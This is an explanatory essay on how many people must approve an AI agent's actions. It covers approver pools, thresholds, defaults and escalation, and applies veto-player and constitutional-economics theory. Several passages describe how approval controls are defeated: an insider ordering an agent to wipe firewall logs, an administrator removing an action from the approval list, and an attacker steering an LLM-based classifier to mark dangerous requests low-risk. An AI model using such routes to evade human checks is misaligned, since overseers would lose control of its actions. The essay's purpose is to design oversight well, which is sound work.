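# How many humans must approve an AI action: setting the number of approvers and the threshold

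## What has to be decided: who can approve, how many must agree, and what happens if they do not

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, works towards a goal by taking actions such as sending emails, changing records, issuing payments or running commands on a server. Organisations that use agents let them take many of these actions unattended but require a person to approve others first. For this they need a rule that sets out who can approve an action, how many people must approve it, and what happens if too few do.

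The number who must agree is hard to set because a higher number makes a harmful action less likely to get through, but also delays useful actions and lets a small minority stop them. The same problem arises in designing legislatures and constitutions. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins treated it as a trade-off between the ability to decide and the ability to stick to a decision, while James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the harm that other people's decisions can do against the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

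### How an agent's action reaches a person

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, defines agents by their independence. Agents work without continuous human intervention towards objectives that their users have only partly specified, and some create further agents to handle parts of the task.

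The model inside the agent only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text becomes an action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions in other programs, such as a database query or a payment. The model outputs a structured call that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software, called the host, then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may produce another call. Before executing a call, the host can check whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues want authorisation to be decided at that point, for each action, instead of through a broad permission given to the agent when it starts.

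When an agent's action needs human approval, the workflow stops and issues a token, as described in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of engineering guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business. An approval application shows the proposed action to a reviewer, then returns the token with a signal of success or failure, depending on the reviewer's answer. According to AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the reviewer should see a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. For a refund, the request might propose paying £140 back to a customer's card because a parcel never arrived, with the courier's record attached and a note of two earlier refunds on the account.

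Some systems let a reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report from an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026, cites the software framework LangChain, which has this option. Editing is convenient when there is only one reviewer. But when two must approve and the second changes, say, the amount, the first has approved a different action, so the count has to start again.

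### Pool, threshold and default

An *approver* is a person whose yes or no helps decide whether a proposed action goes ahead. The *pool* is the n people entitled to approve a given kind of action. The *threshold*, k, is the number of approvals the action needs. A *k-of-n rule* lets the action proceed once any k people in the pool have approved it.

An organisation has to decide who can approve an action before it decides how many approvers must agree. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group tells it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. If the system had asked the insider for approval first, the insider would have said yes. Many systems do ask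 the person who gave the instruction. AWS offers a confirmation feature for applications in which the user and the approver are the same person, and a separate mechanism for organisations that assign review to someone else.

Changing the number of eligible approvers changes the rule, even if the threshold stays the same. For example, 2-of-2 and 2-of-5 rules behave quite differently, although a log of approved actions would show two names beside each entry under either rule.

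| | 2-of-2 | 2-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people who can approve | 1 | 10 |
| People who must withhold approval to block the action | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that enough approvers are available, if each is available 80% of the time | 64% | 99% |
| Chance that a harmful action passes, if each approver would mistakenly say yes 10% of the time | 1% | 8% |

The percentages are illustrative and assume that each approver's availability and mistakes are independent of the others'. Two people reading the same misleading summary on the same screen may well make the same mistake. The last row also assumes that all five people answer and that the request stays open until two have approved it. Under those conditions, the larger pool makes it very unlikely that an absent colleague will block approval, but it multiplies the risk of a bad approval by eight. Someone who wants a bad action approved and can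 choose whom to ask could try ten different pairs of approvers.

A "2-of-5" rule requires two approvals from five people but leaves open what a refusal does. An organisation can let two approvals carry the action even if the other three people object, or it can let the first refusal close the request. The second option makes the rule stricter than its name suggests, because any one of the five can block the action.

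A *wrong approval* lets through an action that someone should have stopped, and a *wrong refusal* stops an action that should have gone ahead. A wrong refusal can happen without bad judgement, for example because the approvers are asleep. Raising the threshold without changing the pool of approvers tends to reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong refusals, while enlarging the pool without changing the threshold tends to do the reverse.

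The *default* is what happens if the threshold is not reached in time. Silence counts as a refusal if the default is to block the action, and as approval if the default is to proceed. When the default is to proceed, the number that matters is how many people must object to stop the action. AWS recommends a time limit on every request, after which the system notifies secondary reviewers, escalates to management or falls back on a safe option, typically blocking the action. Escalation can also change the effective rule. If a 2-of-2 rule brings in three deputies after an hour and then accepts any two of the five, it is a 2-of-5 rule for anyone prepared to wait an hour.

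### Urgency and reversibility

Blocking an action is a safe default only when waiting does little harm. *Urgency* is how fast the loss from waiting grows. *Reversibility* is how completely, quickly and cheaply an organisation can undo an action's effects. An action can be high in one and low in the other, though people tend to combine the two under "high-risk". Together they give four cases.

A single customer refund of ordinary size is neither urgent nor hard to undo. The customer can wait until the afternoon, and the company can reclaim a mistaken payment or write it off. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that nobody had vetted properly and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Sending ten thousand refunds to an attacker's accounts is a different action from refunding one customer, even if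 the agent makes the same tool call each time.

Disconnecting part of a hospital's network during an attack is urgent because malicious software can spread to more machines while the approvers confer. Engineers can reconnect a department once they have dealt with the software, but a patient may suffer lasting harm if a scan reaches the surgeon six hours late. The disconnection therefore counts as reversible only while it is short and the wards have some other way of working.

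Publishing a model's weights is irreversible but not urgent. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer loses little by waiting another week, but it cannot recall the copies after release. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks then spread irreversibly across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

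The worst combination is when an intruder is copying an organisation's data and the agent proposes to wipe the servers. The intruder copies more data with each minute of discussion. Wiping the servers stops the copying but also destroys evidence of how the intruder got in and any data the organisation has not backed up. A recent, tested backup would make this case much more like the hospital's, so reversibility depends partly on what the organisation has prepared in advance.

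### What current guidance leaves open

The 2026 guidance mostly addresses which actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that they want human approval kept for high-impact actions. Bengio and colleagues call for human decisions at defined points, which organisations should match to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite four triggers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. They would also let organisations relax the requirement as an agent proves reliable.

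*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar way of sorting actions, called the "Approval Gate". The system first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to "a human". An action's reversibility and impact determine where it belongs. In the vocabulary above, actions on the low-risk list have a threshold of zero, and no number of approvals can release an action on the forbidden list.

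AWS sets out approval requirements in more detail than most. Actions that only read data proceed without approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Higher-risk operations, such as financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders, need stricter approval, which may mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel, "depending on your risk policy". AWS does not specify how many people "multi-reviewer" means, though it does warn engineers that a badly built approval process can cause the agent's session to shut down after fifteen minutes. Bengio and colleagues also give no number in their principle on human oversight. In most of their product examples, the user is the only possible approver. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, for example, asks the user for confirmation before an action with real-world consequences.

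There is a case for letting each organisation set its own number. The same mistaken payment would affect a bank and a small charity differently, and the charity may not have five people to put in a pool. But the guidance refers organisations to their own policies for the number, so it does not help an organisation that is still writing its policy.

The same action can also fall into different tiers depending on how actions are categorised. One AWS page sorts them by type of operation, which puts a £140 refund in the stricter tier because it is a financial transaction. AWS's other page sorts them by impact and reversibility into three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve), and there the same refund could plausibly run autonomously. In the notify tier, the action goes ahead and the operator is notified, so the threshold is zero there too. Both schemes account for urgency only through time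 limits, and both pages lean towards a safe fallback when time runs out, which for the hospital would leave the attacker connected.

People who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex, as both AWS and Huang and Zhou point out, so sending every action to a human is not a solution. AWS therefore lets a reviewer approve a narrow pattern of operations once, after which matching operations run without a prompt. It advises against approvals with unlimited scope, since these remove human review from a whole class of actions. It also recommends sorting requests with fixed rules, not with a language model alone. If the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker could get it to label a dangerous request low-risk, and even a well-chosen threshold would then never apply to that request.

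### A number in law: Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

European law sets a minimum number of approvers for one narrow use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing faces, voices or other bodily features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule is in the fifth paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The wording quoted is from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026.

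The two-person requirement covers fewer systems than the word "biometric" might suggest. The examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* include searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident and identifying a suspected burglar from a private camera. The requirement does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, or a face scan at the stadium gate, since the visitor actively steps up to the camera. It also does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If the police run the search for the burglar, one officer's confirmation may therefore be enough.

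The requirement also does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the obligations for this class of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the requirement on the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically.

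The article sets a threshold of at least two and a default of no action. This guards only against wrong approvals. If one of two checkers mistakenly rejects a correct match, the paragraph doesn't provide for a third opinion. Article 14 requires two people to act on a match, but it doesn't require two to press the stop button it also mandates. It specifies the qualifications that members of the pool need and leaves the rest of the pool's makeup to the organisation. A security firm with two trained people on the night shift therefore has a 2-of-2 rule, whether or not anyone there chose it, and a firm with twenty has a 2-of-20 rule.

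## Choosing between the ability to act and the ability to commit

Requiring more people to approve a decision makes it harder to take. In a legislature, it also makes the decision harder to undo, because anyone who wants to reverse it needs the same approvals. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins based a theory of democratic government on these two effects. They call an institution's ability to make or change a decision *decisiveness*, and its ability to commit to a decision already made *resoluteness*. They argue that a state can have more of one only by having less of the other.

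### How vetoes add up

A *veto player* is a person or body that can block a change to the status quo. In *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, the introduction to the volume that contains Cox and McCubbins's argument, Haggard and McCubbins point out that a dictatorship has one veto player, while under a rule of unanimity every citizen is one. Most constitutions fall in between and divide the vetoes among, for example, a president, two chambers and a court. Cox and McCubbins call this division the separation of power.

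The effect of vetoes depends on their number and on the extent to which their holders pursue different goals, which is called the separation of purpose. Suppose a president and both chambers belong to one disciplined party and win or lose elections together. Each could stop a bill, but would have little reason to stop one the others want. James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, therefore wanted each branch of government to have "a will of its own".

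The *effective number of vetoes* combines the two. Haggard and McCubbins describe its limits and give no formula. If three veto holders work towards a common goal and share the rewards, the effective number is close to one. If what each gains or loses is independent of the others, it is close to three. The volume appeared at the start of the 2000s, and its classification of countries reflects the politics of the time:

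| | Unified purpose | Separated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Unified power** | United Kingdom | Japan, Czech Republic |
| **Separated power** | Mexico, Taiwan | United States, Argentina, Poland, Chile |

Mexico had a separate president and congress, but a single party had controlled both for decades. In Japan, power was concentrated in a dominant party, but its factions disagreed. The effective number of vetoes is highest in the bottom right-hand cell, where a new law needs the agreement of several bodies that want different things. Few laws pass there, but those that do are likely to last, since repeal needs the same agreement. A company that plans to build a power station and recover the cost over twenty years can therefore have some confidence in the tariff it has been promised. In the top left-hand cell, a government can change the tariff within weeks and change it again later.

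Too many effective vetoes lead to gridlock, in which a state cannot deal with pressing problems, and too few lead to instability, in which nobody can rely on a policy. In the abstract of their chapter *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), Cox and McCubbins group the inability to decide and the inability to pursue a consistent policy together as one of two main ways in which democracies fail to provide public goods. The other is the influence of special interests, which they think also grows with the number of vetoes because each veto holder can demand a side payment.

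In the same volume, Matthew Shugart and Haggard distinguish a president's reactive powers, such as the veto, from proactive powers, such as issuing decrees. Reactive powers make policy more resolute, while proactive powers make it more decisive. In an organisation that uses AI agents, a security chief has a reactive power if they can stop any release, and a proactive power if they can disconnect a network without asking anyone. They may well have both, which makes it hard to tell whether the overall effect is more resolute or more decisive policy.

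### Why an extra veto may change nothing

George Tsebelis developed the most widely used version of this reasoning, veto player theory. According to Tsebelis (1995), change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each collective veto player becomes more cohesive. A divided committee is more likely to accept a change than a united one because a proposal needs the support of only some majority of its members.

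A small example shows how the number of approvers and the distance between their preferences work together. Two managers must both agree to any change in the largest refund an agent may pay without human approval. One wants a limit of £100 and the other wants £300. If the limit is £200, it stays there, because any change would move it further from what one of them wants. If it is £500, both would prefer £300, so they can agree on a cut.

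If a third manager who would like £600 also has to agree, the £500 limit can't be changed either, because the new manager will refuse any reduction and the others will refuse any increase. The range in which the limit cannot move grows from £100–£300 to £100–£600. But if the third manager would like £150, the range stays the same, and the third veto blocks nothing that the first two managers would have accepted.

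Tsebelis counts a body that decides by majority as a single veto player. Each approver has a veto under a 2-of-2 rule, but only the pool as a whole has one under a 2-of-5 rule, so the threshold is a poor measure of the number of vetoes. An organisation that wants a second effective veto has to require approval from a second pool whose members have different interests, for instance two of five engineers and one of three lawyers. Requiring three of the five engineers instead of two makes approval harder but doesn't add anyone with a different view.

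### Which parts of the trade-off apply to AI approvals

A law needs to stay in force to have an effect, and the same vetoes can block both its passage and its repeal. An approved AI action, by contrast, is usually over once the agent has carried it out. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the copies remain in circulation whether one person or ten approved the release. A higher threshold reduces decisiveness by making publication slower and less likely, but it doesn't change how long the effects last.

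Resoluteness matters for standing rules, such as "never publish weights without review". The lists of forbidden and low-risk actions in current guidance are also standing rules, and so is a reviewer's permission for an agent to repeat a narrow type of operation without asking. These rules stay in force until somebody changes them, so they resemble laws much more than a refund does.

A rule therefore needs protection from the people it restrains. Suppose a developer requires three of five approvers to agree before an agent can publish weights, but lets any administrator edit the list of actions that need approval. An administrator who wants to publish can take publication off the list, then tell the agent to proceed, and the log will show no violation. The effective threshold for publishing weights is one, because a single administrator can change the rule. Changing a rule should take at least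 as much agreement as the most dangerous action it covers. Otherwise, people in a hurry will change the rule when they cannot satisfy it.

Another assumption in veto player theory is that things stay as they are when people fail to agree. Organisations can choose a different default for both rules and actions. If a safety rule expires every January unless four of five directors renew it, two directors can end it by doing nothing. A high threshold therefore makes a temporary rule easier to end, although it would protect a permanent rule from repeal.

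If withdrawing a standing permission, such as an agent's access to the payroll system, takes as many approvals as granting it did, a mistaken grant will be hard to correct, just as a bad law can be hard to repeal. However, an organisation can require different numbers of approvals for granting and withdrawing a permission.

### A pledge that its makers could drop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy that ties work on more capable models to safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

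Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes to it, and the board of directors approved them. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but did not need its consent.

Formally, that procedure gave the chief executive, the officer and the board a veto each. But all three run the same company in the same market, so when competition made a pause more costly, it did so for all three. The effective number of vetoes was probably closer to one than to three. The trust was most likely to see the matter differently, but it only had a right to be consulted on this question. No regulator, customer or rival had to agree either.

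Dropping the pledge may not have been a mistake, since a company may have good reason to revise a promise it made when its competitors were further behind. But anyone who relied on the pledge was relying on a few people with similar interests to keep agreeing to it, however firmly it was worded. A veto for the trust would have made the pledge more durable, but also harder to revise when revision was justified.

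### Four countries in the Asian financial crisis

If too few veto players and too many are both harmful, governments with an intermediate number should do best. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, tested this idea on the financial crisis that spread through Southeast Asia in 1997, asking why investment collapsed in some countries and merely fell in others. He argued that investors fear both a government that cannot change course and one that changes course constantly, so the risk they face is U-shaped when plotted against the number of veto players.

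| Country | Veto players | Policy during the crisis | Loss of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least 6 | Rigid | Severe |
| Philippines | 3, occasionally joined by the Supreme Court | Slow but workable | Least severe |
| Malaysia | 1, the leadership of the ruling party | Volatile | Severe |
| Indonesia | 1, the president | Volatile | Most severe |

In March 1997, Thailand's finance minister announced that ten weak finance companies had sixty days to raise more capital. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of those companies and blocked the measure. In June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies, and the second-largest party in the coalition blocked that too. By late July the central bank had lent the sixteen companies a sum equal to about 10% of the country's annual output.

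Malaysia's government had no such difficulty acting. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, began with public spending and support for share prices. In December 1997 his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut the budget by 18% and postponed large infrastructure projects. By the following summer Mahathir had reversed the policy again. He suspended the currency's convertibility at the end of August 1998 and dismissed Anwar a day later.

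Before the crisis, the Philippines had looked the weakest of the four countries, with a credit rating of 62 out of 100 in September 1996 against Malaysia's 80. Its congress delayed a tax reform until December 1997, and its Supreme Court struck down a law on oil prices in the middle of the crisis. Both setbacks ended in a compromise. The president could also cut departmental spending by 25% without congress, but he needed its approval to spend more than the approved budget.

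Thailand and the Philippines both had several weak parties in their legislatures. A Thai prime minister could lose his government if one coalition partner walked out, so each partner had a veto. A Philippine president, whom voters elected separately, needed a majority in each chamber but could assemble it from any willing members. MacIntyre therefore counts each chamber as one veto player. The Thai arrangement resembles a 6-of-6 approval rule, and the Philippine one a 4-of-6 rule.

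Four countries are weak evidence for a curve, and MacIntyre writes that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here". Thailand's economy was already slowing when the crisis began. The Philippines had returned to international capital markets only in 1993 and had built up less short-term foreign debt, which may partly explain why its crisis was milder. The case histories are better evidence. They show that vetoes stopped particular measures in Thailand and that the absence of vetoes allowed particular reversals in Malaysia, but not that three is the right number of vetoes for a state or a company.

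### Stability and credibility

The Thai case also shows that policy can be stable even when a government's promises are not credible. Vetoes kept existing policy in place, so investors had good reason to believe that the government would leave the finance companies alone and little reason to believe its promises to reform them.

Many AI safety commitments are promises of that kind. A pledge to pause development under certain conditions has to survive until those conditions arise, which calls for a high threshold for amending it. The developer also has to be able to carry out the pause when the time comes. If pausing requires five signatures from people with different interests, the pledge is less believable, even if nobody can repeal it.

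Delegating a decision to an independent body is a common way to make a promise credible, as when governments let a central bank set interest rates. MacIntyre notes that the bank's independence is more secure where several veto players would have to agree to overturn it, and he cites statistical work by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage. An outside safety reviewer with the power to stop a release is in much the same position. If one executive can end the reviewer's contract, the reviewer can block releases only as long as that executive tolerates it.

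### Whom the decision-makers answer to

A larger study, *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* by Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti, casts doubt on how much the number of vetoes explains. It examined 44 countries that had to devalue their currencies in the wave that followed Thailand's devaluation. It measured each country's recovery as average growth in 1997–2002 minus average growth in 1990–97. It then compared how well recovery was explained by the obstacles a leader faced in changing policy and by the size of the leader's "winning coalition", the part of the population whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

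The size of the coalition was the more robust predictor. A leader who depends on a few people can keep them loyal with private favours. In a large coalition, each member's share of those favours is smaller, so policies that benefit the whole country become a better way to stay in power. The study covers growth after one type of shock, mostly in developing countries, and the correlation may have other explanations. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because approvers do not stand for election. Still, it would be unwise to debate at length whether a release needs three approvers or four if all of them report to an executive whose bonus depends on that release.

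Hicken and colleagues also note that in a severe crisis every veto player may prefer change to the status quo, so having several vetoes would not block action. In the hospital attack, the approvers may all agree that the network should be disconnected, and the delay comes from waking them. Theories of gridlock are about disagreement, so they offer little help when approvers would say yes but cannot be reached.

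### When the same people decide again and again

A more fundamental objection is that the trade-off may not hold. In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) observed that Chile's policies are more credible than Argentina's and adjust better to shocks. They also compared a wider set of countries, controlling for income, region and type of legal system. Neither countries with more stable policies nor those with more veto players were less adaptable.

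Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Haggard and McCubbins define decisiveness as the ability to change policy, so a more decisive state is less resolute almost by definition. *How Do Political Institutions Work?* (Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi, 2008), an earlier draft of the argument, defines adaptability as the ability to change policy for the right reasons and stability as the ability not to change it for the wrong ones, so a state can have both. The remaining dispute is whether adding veto players helps or hinders. The missing correlation does not settle this, since well-governed countries may do well on both counts for reasons unrelated to vetoes.

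Tommasi and colleagues therefore also model how more vetoes could help. Three groups have preferred policies that form an equilateral triangle on a map of possible policies. A group's loss is the square of the distance between its preferred policy and the chosen one. In each of two periods, two randomly chosen groups hold seats, and both must agree. Between the periods, a shock such as a change in costs moves every group's preferred policy by the same amount. In the first period, the seat-holders can leave the policy open to revision or lock it.

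If the sides of the triangle have length 1, the two seat-holders each lose 0.25 by settling halfway between their positions. If they leave the policy open, each has a two-in-three chance of holding a seat again and losing another 0.25, and a one-in-three chance of being shut out and losing 0.75 under the policy the other two choose. The expected loss in the second period is about 0.42. If they lock the policy, the expected loss is 0.25 plus the variance of the shock, because nobody can adjust to it. They will therefore lock the policy whenever that variance is below about 0.17, although everyone would benefit from being able to adjust.

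With three seats, no group can be excluded. The groups agree on a policy in the middle of the triangle, and each loses about 0.33 in either period. Locking the policy would only add the loss from the shock, so they never do it. In this model, an extra veto makes policy more adaptable because it removes the reason to lock it.

Something similar could happen inside an AI developer. A safety team that expects to lose its say in the next reorganisation has a reason to get its preferred limits written into contracts or public pledges that are hard to revise, even if it suspects the limits will soon be out of date. A team whose say is permanent can accept limits that are open to review.

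Repeated dealings can also make people more willing to give way. Scartascini and colleagues imagine a university committee that must agree unanimously on how to spend its budget for visiting professors. Some years, one department has the chance to attract an outstanding scholar, which would benefit the whole university. If the committee met only once, the member who made the proposal would keep nearly all the money for their own department. Members who expect to meet every year can give the money to the department with the best opportunity and count on the same treatment later. In the 2010 paper, giving more people a veto strengthens this arrangement, because anyone who breaks it has to share the proceeds with more people.

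The arrangement depends on members who expect to keep meeting and who care enough about later years. The heads of product, security and legal affairs may fit that description when they revise an approval policy each quarter, since each will sometimes want a change that mainly burdens the others. Two people on a night rota deciding whether a refund is fraudulent fit it much less well, because they have nothing to trade and may never share a shift again.

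## Weighing the harm of bad decisions against the cost of agreement

Veto player theory explains why an extra approval can make change harder, but not when the protection justifies the added difficulty. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to decide this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They estimate how much one person who will live under the rule can expect to lose at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold with the smallest expected loss.

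### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The first part of the loss is the *external cost*, the harm a person expects from decisions that others can make without that person's consent. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for road repairs out of a property tax and lets any resident order one. Suppose the town has seven households, and a repair costs £7,000 but is worth £2,000 to the household whose street is repaired. That household pays £1,000 of the bill, so it orders the repair. Once all seven have done the same, each has paid £7,000 for a benefit of £2,000.

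Fewer wasteful repairs go through if two households must agree on each one, and fewer still if three must agree. The external cost falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because no household will consent to a repair that leaves it worse off. A household that stands to lose may still consent if the others compensate it, as the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, explains.

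The second part is the *decision cost*, which is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach the required agreement. It rises with the threshold, and Buchanan and Tullock expect it to rise very steeply near unanimity. If C(k) is the external cost when k people must agree and D(k) is the decision cost, the best threshold is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k). They express it as a fraction of the group, K/N. A bare majority has no special status on either curve, and they see little difference between 51% and 49%.

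Both costs cover many future decisions. Someone choosing a rule in advance cannot tell which side of each vote they will be on, so they have a selfish reason to pick a rule that suits the average member. An organisation can get some of this benefit by setting thresholds before anyone has a request waiting. But the head of a product team already knows that most requests will come from her team. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their reasoning has little relevance where people can predict the coalitions and one coalition already dominates.

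### Anyone may act, or one named person may act

A threshold of one can mean that any member of the group may act alone, or that only one named person may. A commissioner who alone decides on road repairs is less of a danger to the average taxpayer than a rule that lets any resident order them.

In terms of approvals, the first rule is 1-of-7 and the second is 1-of-1. If any of seven managers can release an agent's purchases from a shared budget, the budget's safety depends on the least careful of them. If only one named manager can approve purchases, the other six can no longer release them, but purchases stop when that manager is on holiday. People who expect to be the named decider also expect no external cost, so they are poor judges of whether the arrangement is safe.

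### Different rules for different actions

Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to use one threshold for every activity. When a decision could take away someone's property, the harm people can expect from others' decisions stays high until almost everyone must agree, so they may accept slow bargaining in return for protection. For example, changing the permitted use of a plot of land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. For most public services, such as fire prevention or mosquito control, a bad decision does less damage and a lower threshold is enough. They also recognise that using the same rule for many activities can save effort, which is a reason not to set a separate threshold for every tool an agent can call.

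An example with a group of seven shows how the best threshold changes. Suppose the external cost is 2(7 − k)² and the decision cost is k², in arbitrary units. The lowest total in each case is in bold.

| Threshold (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if decision costs triple | Total if external costs quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1 | 73 | 75 | 289 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 54 | 62 | 204 |
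| 3 | 32 | 9 | 41 | **59** | 137 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 34 | 66 | 88 |
| 5 | 8 | 25 | **33** | 83 | 57 |
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 38 | 110 | **44** |
| 7 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 147 | 49 |

At ordinary costs, the best rule is 5-of-7. Urgency raises the decision costs of each further approval, because losses mount while people confer, and tripling the decision costs lowers the best threshold to three. Irreversibility raises the external costs, because a bad decision does more harm, and quadrupling them raises the best threshold to six. A small error in the threshold may not matter much. At ordinary costs, a threshold of four is only one unit worse than five, so a long argument over which to use could easily do more harm than choosing the slightly worse one.

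Only the ratio between the two costs affects the choice of threshold. Wiping servers while an intruder copies data is both urgent and irreversible. If this triples decision costs and quadruples external costs, the best threshold is still five, but the lowest possible total rises from 33 to 107. A tested backup that returned external costs to their ordinary level would cut the total to 59, with a threshold of three.

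Buchanan and Tullock argue that charging people for the public services they use can replace a stricter voting rule, because it leaves them less able to benefit at others' expense. Similarly, a company could charge the department that requests an agent's action for any damage the action does. The department would then have more reason to check its own requests, so a lower approval threshold might be enough.

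The same calculation can help decide whether an agent should do a job at all. Suppose staff could do the work by hand at a total cost of 50. At ordinary costs, the agent is better only with a threshold of three or more. If decision costs triple and the cost of manual work stays the same, the agent is worse at every threshold.

The example has a best threshold in the middle because its formulas use squares. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, notes that a single answer between the extremes is guaranteed only if the cost curves are convex, meaning here that each additional approver removes less harm than the one before and adds more decision cost. If the formulas are instead linear, with harm 2(7 − k) and decision cost k, the best threshold at ordinary costs is seven, and tripling the decision costs lowers it to one. Urgency lowers the threshold in both versions,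 but much more in the linear version.

Decision costs may well follow a different curve from the one in the table. If seven approvers are already on a call, getting a fourth approval takes hardly more effort than getting a third. Nguyen adds that people are easier to persuade once others have agreed, which also flattens the curve, although an approver who says yes because a colleague did adds little protection. An organisation needs its own error rates and response times before it can treat a result like 5-of-7 as more than an illustration.

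### Replacing a stubborn member

In the book's eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare the cost of getting Q particular people all to agree with the cost of getting agreement from any Q members of a larger group of N. In their diagram, both costs rise with Q, but the second stays lower until Q equals N, where the two are equal. Five approvals are therefore harder to get under a 5-of-5 rule than under a 5-of-7 rule.

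The difference comes from the *hold-out*, an approver who withholds consent to gain a concession. Suppose a software release is worth £50,000 to a company and needs approval from all five department heads. The head of legal affairs could refuse until she gets money for another lawyer, and the company would be better off paying anything up to £50,000 than cancelling the release. If the rule instead requires approval from any five of seven people, the company can ask one of the other two. If that takes an afternoon and costs £500, she cannot expect much more than £500 for her consent.

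Some towns had a "20 per cent protest rule", under which objections from a fifth of the neighbouring owners blocked a change in land use. Buchanan and Tullock argue that getting consent from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because an owner who refuses a reasonable offer of compensation cannot count on enough neighbours joining the protest and may end up with nothing.

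Whether an approver can be replaced depends on who is available that day. If two people are on leave, a 5-of-7 rule works like a 5-of-5 rule, and any of the remaining five can hold out. Spare approvers may not help much if they report to the head of legal affairs. The number of possible replacements also affects how easily an outsider could bribe or pressure the group.

Approvers have little to bargain over when an action is routine. A support worker who refuses to approve a £140 refund is unlikely to want anything in return, so the main drawback of requiring agreement is the time it takes. Hold-outs are a bigger danger in decisions about releases, budgets and the approval rules themselves, where an approver may have a project of their own to advance.

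Agreement is also harder to reach in larger groups. A majority takes 51 people in a group of 100 citizens and 501 in a group of 1,000. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that small groups can use stricter rules, and that the smallest unit that contains most of a decision's effects should make that decision. A support team could approve refunds by itself, while a change to the customer database needs approvers from every department that relies on it.

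People with very different interests need more protection from one another's decisions than people with similar interests do, and they find it harder to agree. Requiring approval from lawyers as well as engineers will therefore probably lead to longer arguments.

### Groups that chose their own threshold

Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested whether people choose thresholds as the theory predicts in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*. They put 85 people recruited at a university into 17 groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group first voted on how many yes votes its next decision would need. One member then proposed a point on a grid. Each member had a different preferred point and lost money in proportion to the distance between that point and the group's choice. This loss represented the external cost. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected,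 which represented the decision cost.

The table gives the average threshold that participants voted for.

| Loss per unit of distance | Fee of $0.50 per vote | Fee of $1 per vote | Fee of $2 per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

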